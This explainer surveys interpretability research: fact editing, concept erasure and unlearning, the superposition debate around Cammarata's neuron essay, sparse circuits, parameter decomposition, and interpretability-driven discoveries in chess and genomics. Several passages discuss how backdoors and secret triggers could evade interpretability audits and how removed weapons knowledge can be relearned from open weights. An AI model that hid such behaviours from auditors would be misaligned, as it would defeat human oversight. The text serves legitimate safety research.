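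The first step is to find where the model retrieves the fact. The researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" until it no longer outputs "Seattle". They then restore the original activations one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. These tend to be the MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

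The second step treats part of that MLP as a table *W* that turns a key *k* (the Space Needle) into a value (facts about it). To make it return a new value *v* instead, the simplest edit is

*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Suppose *W* leaves every list unchanged, *k* is [1, 1] and the new value is [3, 1]. The edited table has the rows [2, 1] and [0, 1], and it turns [1, 1] into [3, 1] as intended. The key [1, −1], which is at right angles to the first, still gives [1, −1]. But [1, 0], which overlaps with the edited key, now gives [2, 0]. Meng and colleagues use a more elaborate formula to limit this kind of damage to other facts.

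A successful edit doesn't show that tracing found where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the results of this kind of tracing didn't predict which layer was best to edit. They could change a fact by editing layers where tracing gave no reason to think the model stored it.

### Removing a whole concept

Editing one fact at a time is hopeless for a subject such as a family of weapons, which a model knows through thousands of connected facts. Barez and colleagues use PISCES as their example of removing a concept entirely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. (Two of them, Fazl Barez and Mor Geva, also worked on the survey.) Unlike steering, PISCES alters the parameters, and does so only once:

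1. Take the vectors that the MLPs add to the residual stream. These are fixed parameters, so there is no need to run any text through the model to get them.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to split each vector into features.
3. Identify the features that belong to the unwanted concept, with the help of automated labelling.
4. Remove those features from every vector that contains them, and write the edited vectors back into the model.

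The toy model from the first section can illustrate the last step. If the unwanted concept has the direction [0.6, 0, 0.8] and one MLP vector is [2, 1, 3], the vector's reading along that direction is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 times the direction leaves [−0.16, 1, 0.12], which has a reading of zero, and the middle entry hasn't changed. But the reading along the overlapping direction for medical vocabulary, [0, 0.6, 0.8], falls from 3.0 to about 0.7. How much a removal damages neighbouring knowledge therefore depends on how cleanly the autoencoder separates the features.

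Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. At best, it reduced a model's accuracy on questions about the concept being removed to 7.7%, which they describe as only a modest gain over the leading alternatives. The gains were larger in specificity (how well the model kept its other knowledge), at up to 31%, and in robustness, at up to 38%. All three figures are best cases, so a developer with one particular concept to remove should expect less.

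Robustness here means that the knowledge doesn't come back. A model that has stopped answering questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that distinguishes the two. Deeb and Roger took models from which other methods had supposedly removed a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test, so any that returned must still have been in the parameters. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before the removal.

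PISCES resists relearning up to 38% better than the methods its inventors compared it with, as one would hope from a method that edits the knowledge where it is stored. That doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. How much this matters depends on who has the parameters. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls any further training and can test for relearning first. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, and the people most likely to try to restore its knowledge of weapons are the ones the removal was meant to stop.

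## Whether a network can be fully taken apart

Tracing a fact or finding a persona feature explains one piece of a network, but the rest could still contain a hidden goal. Some researchers therefore want to break a whole network down into parts that people can understand, and for years they have disagreed about whether its neurons could be those parts.

### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues found much of it surprisingly readable. *Zoom In* (2020) showed that it assembled circle detectors from curve detectors, and dog-head detectors from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But neuron 4e:55 fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several things that seem unrelated.

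Language models looked harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), on the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 on the study's 14-point interpretability scale.

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it, a distinction drawn in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The best-known account of the explanation is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), also on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, but the network can space them 120 degrees apart:

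*a* = [1, 0], *b* = [−0.5, 0.87], *c* = [−0.5, −0.87]

When only *a* is active, the activation is [1, 0], and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero removes the two false readings. When *a* and *b* are both active, the activation is [0.5, 0.87] and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the correct features are still positive, but at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every dot product is zero.

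The arrangement therefore works only when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs, and two or more on about 0.03%. The network gains a third feature, and its readings are distorted on about 1% of the inputs where any feature is active. If each feature were active half the time, readings would be distorted on half of all inputs.

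In this network, the second neuron's activation rises with *b* and falls with *c*, whatever those features represent. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would change the mixture in each neuron but leave the readings equally good, so the mixture doesn't reveal what the features mean. If real networks work like this, researchers can't understand them by reading their neurons. They have to find the directions first, which is what sparse autoencoders are for.

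Whether networks work like this may depend on how many neurons they have. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves this for networks whose inputs have a few independent causes at a time and whose activations cannot be negative. The best arrangement gives each neuron one cause if there are enough neurons, and spreads the causes over many neurons if there are too few.

### Cammarata's change of mind

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, withdrew the example he had helped make famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition and that researchers can study most neurons directly. Looking again at the images that activate neuron 4e:55, he noticed that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both contain a V shape. A bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate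 it, and round shapes suppress it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

This is a good test to have passed. An older explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are polysemantic neurons*, points out that a neuron for a shared property should respond to other things with that property, but reports that neurons like this one responded only to cats and cars.

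Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements that later models have adopted, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was interpretable, but he reports that 99 to 100% are in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, they should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron.

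He calls most of the remaining untidiness recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step has a reason, though the mixture might look arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and he says it depends on how weak an activation still counts and how different two uses must be to count as separate jobs. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The same neuron often detects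 that the next word is "boat", but the auditing tool used only the preceding text, so the neuron appeared to have unrelated jobs.

Counting poles makes the figure somewhat generous. In the network with three features and two neurons, both poles of the second neuron and the positive pole of the first have one job each. Three of the four poles would pass, even though the network was built to have superposition. Cammarata puts less weight on the percentage than on why things share a neuron, and his evidence for that is the growth of neurons during training.

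### Why 90% cannot be set against 1.7%

Much of the excitement came from comparing the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI. The 2023 project covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a model then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some text. A neuron passed if the predictions had a correlation of at least about 0.7 with the real activations, which means explaining about half the variance (0.7² = 0.49). Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, passed.

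The two figures come from different models and measure different things, and the earlier test was much stricter. An auditor can recognise a neuron that responds to the Titanic without being able to predict how strongly it will fire on each word of a page about steam engines. A neuron could also fail the 2023 test because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the essay an important update, also says it does not show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

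*AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, offers a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points. But the test was again the looser one, so it is unclear how much of the 70% is due to better tools and how much to an easier question.

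*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, again tests descriptions by prediction. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and described each in words. Given only the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. In the most demanding test, the team switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, though only for strong activations.

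These descriptions are much better than those the field had in 2023. But random text is an easy comparison. The team found a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would still do well against random text. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions that fit in a short description.

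### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Barez and colleagues give an example of a stricter definition, in which a neuron stands for "blue" if its activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing it pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. The Titanic neuron would not meet the requirement that activation be close to zero for everything else.

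According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Leo Gao of OpenAI was among the interpretability researchers who thought the work was only fine, judging by a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. These comments came before Goodfire published the companion paper, which partly answers Potts's complaint but does little to answer Hilton's.

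Small models do contain neurons that fit the old picture, in which one neuron responds to unrelated things. In *DUNE* (2026), one neuron of Gemma 3 270M responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The second neuron's description scored 0.93 on an automated test, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. But Gemma 3 270M, with 270 million parameters, is far smaller than the models in Cammarata's audits, and he would expect its neurons to be coarse.

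Part of the disagreement disappears if researchers look at what a neuron outputs instead of what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

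Nanda also objects that neurons harmless by themselves might be harmful in combination. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of neurons that work together, without specifying their functions in advance. A group is sufficient if the model's predictions stay nearly the same when researchers remove the other MLP neurons in the same layers. In one case, six neurons and four that are always on replaced all the MLP computation in six layers. The predictions changed by a median KL divergence of 0.053, where 0 would mean no change. Many other prompts remain unexplained, either because their computation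 is spread over too many neurons or because the search missed the groups.

The number of neurons involved also limits how much of a network's computation a person can follow. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the same rise in error.

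| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. Goodfire's test also left one MLP untouched, the shared expert that every token passes through. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept was about 18% instead of 7.8%.

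A small average error can hide the loss of a rare behaviour, such as a backdoor. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.0 per token, and removing the weak activations breaks a behaviour that occurs on one token in 10,000, adding 10 to the loss there. The average loss rises by 0.001, or 0.05%, which is far below the 2.9%.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may still occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks compress features there, where compression is more necessary, and not in the MLP neurons, because compressing everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers who read the residual stream still have to find directions.

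Neurons have already been of some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested them as ready-made tools. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions, and these usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

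### Training a network with few connections

Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, so the network's circuits are hard to draw even if every neuron has a clear job. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training models in which nearly all the parameters are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries in every table of parameters and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero.

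One of their test tasks was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this is small enough to describe in full:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any quotation mark.
2. A second neuron there goes up for double quotation marks and down for single ones.
3. In a later layer, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
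4. The model converts the copied signal into the matching closing mark.

To check such circuits, the team confirmed that the model could still do the task with everything else removed, but not with only the circuit removed. Across a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

Understanding one circuit also let them predict a mistake. The model determines how many brackets should close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Longer text should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did.

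Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers could not yet scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping them interpretable. A company would not sell such a model, so understanding one is of little help in understanding the models it does sell. The OpenAI team tried to address this by training a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary model.

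A less demanding restriction is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons from a model trained this way, then used each description to pick out the text that activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which was 43% better than its result for an ordinary model with the same prediction error. One neuron activated on the moral at the end of a story. These neurons are easier to describe, but the connections between them are as dense as before.

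### Splitting up the parameters

Activations change with the input, so any catalogue of them depends on which texts the researchers ran. The parameters stay the same, and everything the model can do must come from them. Lee Sharkey's team, now at Goodfire, therefore tries to divide the parameters into separate mechanisms.

Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* gives another reason. Some networks represent the days of the week as points around a circle, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. A list of seven separate day features would omit the circle, so it wouldn't explain how the network gets from Monday to Tuesday.

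*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes one way to make the split, by writing each table of parameters as a sum of simpler tables that each read one direction and write one direction. For example, the table with rows [1, 1] and [2, −2] is the sum of a part *A*, with rows [1, 1] and [0, 0], and a part *B*, with rows [0, 0] and [2, −2]. For the input [1, 1], the whole table and *A* alone both give [2, 0], so *B* contributes nothing. For [1, −1], the whole table gives [0, 4], all of it from *B*. Both parts read both entries of the input, so a researcher who looked at one entry at a time would find neither.

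In a real network nobody knows the parts beforehand, so training has to find them. The parts must add up to the original parameters, and each input should need as few of them as possible. The method also removes random amounts of the parts predicted to be unnecessary for an input and requires the output to stay the same. This guards against a decomposition that looks good only because researchers removed the unnecessary parts in one convenient way.

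The 2025 work used toy models. Goodfire has since applied a successor called VPD to a language model. Linsefors cites it as evidence because it found fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more. But the parts the method can separate depend on the training text. A mechanism that the text never activates, such as one that responds only to a secret trigger, remains in the parameters, but nothing in the training separates it into its own part.

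In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says he expects researchers to use several tools rather than one, with parameter decomposition for the attention steps and a different method for the residual stream. He expects MLPs to need little extra because he thinks they are already fairly sparse.

### Three explanations of one small network

Researchers can check whether a complete explanation of a network is right when the network is tiny and trained on a problem from algebra. Nobody can do this for a large model. In one such problem, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and this one S5. The network is given two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that matches them, so there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400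 possible inputs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) gave the first explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle *g* by a matrix ρ(*g*), such that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. Chughtai's team concluded that the network does this multiplication and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

tr( ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹ )

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. With the simplest matrices, which just record where each card goes, this score is the number of cards that *c* puts in the right place. The correct answer scores 5, and a wrong one at most 3.

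Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on the same problem and found a different algorithm. They concluded that the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to fourth place and the second moves the fourth card to third, the combined shuffle must be one of the 24 that move the top card to third. A few more facts of this kind narrow these to one. They argued that much of the evidence for the matrix explanation also fitted theirs.

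In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2025) report that the neurons' parameters contain finite sets of vectors which the matrices only shuffle among themselves. Neither earlier team had described this structure, and it helps to explain why one found matrices and the other cosets.

Wu's team also checked the explanation more strictly by turning it into a proof, a calculation that uses the explained structure to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every question. The proof has to count anything the explanation omits as a possible error, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to try all 14,400 questions. They could not get a meaningful guarantee using only the two earlier explanations.

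Careful researchers proposed the first two explanations and supported both with experiments. A safety case based on either would have relied on an incomplete account of a network with a single hidden layer. The third explanation still gave no 95% guarantee for more than half of the networks. Anyone could have checked all of these networks faster by hand-built enumeration than through years of argument about mechanisms.

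Nobody can test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, so a guarantee would have to come from the explanation of how the model works. Someone would also have to define exactly the property they want to prove, and "does not deceive the user" so far has no exact definition, unlike "outputs the correct shuffle".

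## Learning new science from a trained model

Mathematicians already knew how shuffles combine, so taking those small networks apart could reveal only how the networks computed the result. But a network that outperforms people may have learned something people don't know. The usual example is move 37 in the second game Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

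A game-playing program can win by examining far more positions than a person could, so superhuman play doesn't require superhuman knowledge. But if a model does contain knowledge that people lack, interpretability might extract it.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) still found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

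AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these estimates to compare possible continuations. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that AlphaZero chooses some continuations because they have more of the concept (or less, if the plan is to avoid something). They searched for concepts in four steps:

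1. Pick positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagree about the best move. These positions probably depend on something the program learned late in training.
2. Take the continuation that AlphaZero prefers and several worse ones from its search, and record the network's activations along each.
3. Find the vector *v* with the smallest total size (the sum of its entries, ignoring signs) for which *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activation on the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ the activation on a worse one.
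4. Collect other positions where the same vector separates the preferred continuation from a worse one. These become puzzles that illustrate the concept.

Suppose *z*⁺ − *z*⁻ is [1, 0, 2] after the first move and [−1, 1, 2] after the second. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so we require a gap of at least 1. The smallest vector that works is then [0, 0, 0.5], which gives a gap of exactly 1 after both moves. Its first entry is zero because the first entry of *z*⁺ − *z*⁻ has opposite signs after the two moves.

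Most vectors found this way are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They picked a version that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped significantly less. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

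The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, then from the main directions in its activations on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if the version rebuilt from AlphaZero's games always had the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

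The novelty filter compares games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play. So the evidence that the concepts were new to people also depends on how the grandmasters responded to them.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve 12 to 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

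| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The average gain would still be more than twice that.

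A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group. The early version of AlphaZero also trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated positions before taking the same test. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from learning to expect strange moves, though they think top players are less prone to this. AlphaZero's own move counted as the right answer, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

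In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5 first, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

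The researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Any new knowledge the grandmasters gained came from examples, and nobody has yet put it into words. Other researchers can use the published puzzles but can't repeat the extraction, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Medicine offers a more independent check, since a doctor's diagnosis doesn't depend on the model. Blood contains fragments of DNA released by dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA that included such fragments. The data also recorded methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that helps control which genes are active. The company then built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease.

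Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, examines what the classifier relied on. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the last layer of Pleiades. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and estimated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

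Goodfire had expected the model to rely on methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

To check the finding, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier without Pleiades. Goodfire started with seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in total, and kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. Choosing 11 measures from 2,478 with data from only 81 people can easily produce a classifier that fits only those people, so the important test was on 25 people from a separate study.

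| What the classifier used | AUROC on the second group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The final classifier performed at chance on patients with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't detect just any brain disease. A second dataset supports the marker only weakly, since the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap a great deal. No laboratory experiment has shown why the fragments would differ. Goodfire accepts that length might track either the disease or something about how the samples were collected, and said that validation on larger groups was underway. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering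 a foundation model, but the original write-up's "early proof-of-concept" is a better description.

### A virus feature in a genome model

Evo 2 is an open model from the Arc Institute, trained on DNA from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the model's internal representations correspond to known biological features. These include the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene's transcript that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out) and prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Goodfire helped find the representations by training sparse autoencoders on one of the model's layers.

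One feature in Evo 2, number 19746, seemed to mark prophages, although the model had been trained without labels. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), who did not build Evo 2, tested the feature in *LAMBDA* on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active almost exactly where the prophages were, and in others it was noisy or marked the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored 0.11 higher than the classifier.

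The second dataset therefore confirmed that the feature is related to prophages, but also showed that biologists have better ways of finding them. A genome model might still be useful for finding unfamiliar viruses, because the most accurate conventional tools search for genes that resemble known viral ones. Lindsey and colleagues built classifiers on several genome models, which flagged 305 regions missing from the reference list. The team reviewed the genes in each region by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The 22 may be new finds, but they came from trained classifiers and the team did not test them in a laboratory.

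### Whether a simpler method would have found it

A model trained on biological data will learn many patterns that a biologist could have found with simple statistics. Geneformer and scGPT, for example, are trained on records of which genes are active in single cells, and biologists would like to extract from them which genes regulate which others. But two genes can be active in the same cells without either regulating the other, for instance because a third gene controls both. A table of correlations is enough to show which genes are active together.

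*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) concluded that the models' attention weights mostly reflect which genes are active together and contain no regulatory signal of their own. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, reached a similar conclusion with autoencoders. Both results count against the claim that these models have learned how genes control one another, at least in a form that current tools can read. An experimenter can test whether one gene controls another by switching off the first and checking whether the second's activity changes.

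The Alzheimer's marker is harder to judge by this standard, because the final classifier is a simple statistical method that anyone with the data could have built without Pleiades, provided they thought of trying fragment length. Goodfire claims only that interpretability helps researchers decide which of many hypotheses to test first. Showing that this saved effort would require a comparison with a plain search through the obvious candidates, which might well have included fragment length because of its use in cancer. The chess study needs a similar comparison, since players had already picked up ideas from AlphaZero by studying its games.

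Reporting only successes can also mislead. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) tested several interpretability methods on models that predict where proteins bind to DNA. The methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction, missed DNA patterns that biologists already knew mattered, or failed to reflect how the model had made its decision. Most research in the area uses one method and reports a few examples where it worked. Zhou and colleagues want studies to be more like clinical trials, with a planned design and a duty to report failures.

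In May 2026, the non-profit research organisation Biohub (2026) reported that its protein models had designed new molecules to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88% of the compact designs worked, and 15 to 29% of those derived from antibodies did. These tests provide much stronger evidence than the Alzheimer's study does, but they confirm the designs and do little to show whether anyone has correctly interpreted a feature inside the model.

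### Why outside facts matter for safety

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that interpretability is limited as a way of doing science because it interprets the model and not the world. Safety research aims to understand the model itself, and it can use known facts about the world to check interpretations. A researcher who thinks a feature marks prophages can compare it with 386 verified ones, but an auditor who thinks a feature marks an intention to deceive has no comparable set to check against. Models with planted flaws also supply known answers, but their makers may have made the flaws unnaturally easy or hard to find. Prophages avoid this problem because they occur naturally.

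This check tests the interpretation and the model together, so a failure has to be interpreted carefully. If the fragment-length classifier had failed on the second group of patients, Goodfire might have misread Pleiades, or it might have correctly found that the model relied on a quirk of the Oxford samples. The second outcome would be a success for interpretability, because finding such shortcuts is one of the things safety researchers want these tools for.

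Confirming a finding in a second group of patients can mislead in the same way. Fragment length could predict Alzheimer's even if Pleiades ignored it, so the confirmation cannot establish what the model uses. Researchers need evidence from inside the model, such as whether its diagnoses change when they remove the length features.

A surprising finding is a better test of an interpretability method than an expected one. When researchers find what they were looking for, they may have read their knowledge into the model, and a language model that labels features can introduce the same bias. Goodfire expected to find methylation but found fragment length, so its expectations probably didn't produce the result. If larger studies confirm the marker, they will also be good evidence for the method.

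Interpretability methods that work well on biological facts might still fail on motives, which have no agreed boundaries and may not correspond to a single feature. But poor results on biological facts would be a reason to doubt the methods on motives too, and scientific models let researchers test how well the methods work. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that autoencoder features from Evo 2 were easier to interpret than the raw activations in 42 of 55 tests on known genomic concepts. The researchers could identify the 13 exceptions only because biologists had already labelled the genome.

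## Sparse autoencoders and the shared libraries built around them

OpenAI found the toxic persona in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, and Goodfire used another to find the fragment-length features in Pleiades. Similar work requires a trained autoencoder, labels for its features, and software that can run the autoencoder inside a model. Most researchers outside the large companies could not produce all three alone, so they depend on what others share.

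### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list *f* of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation *x̂*:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of parameters, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Google DeepMind uses a version called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, sets entries below it to zero, and leaves the others unchanged.

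Training adjusts the parameters and thresholds to reduce the average of this loss:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

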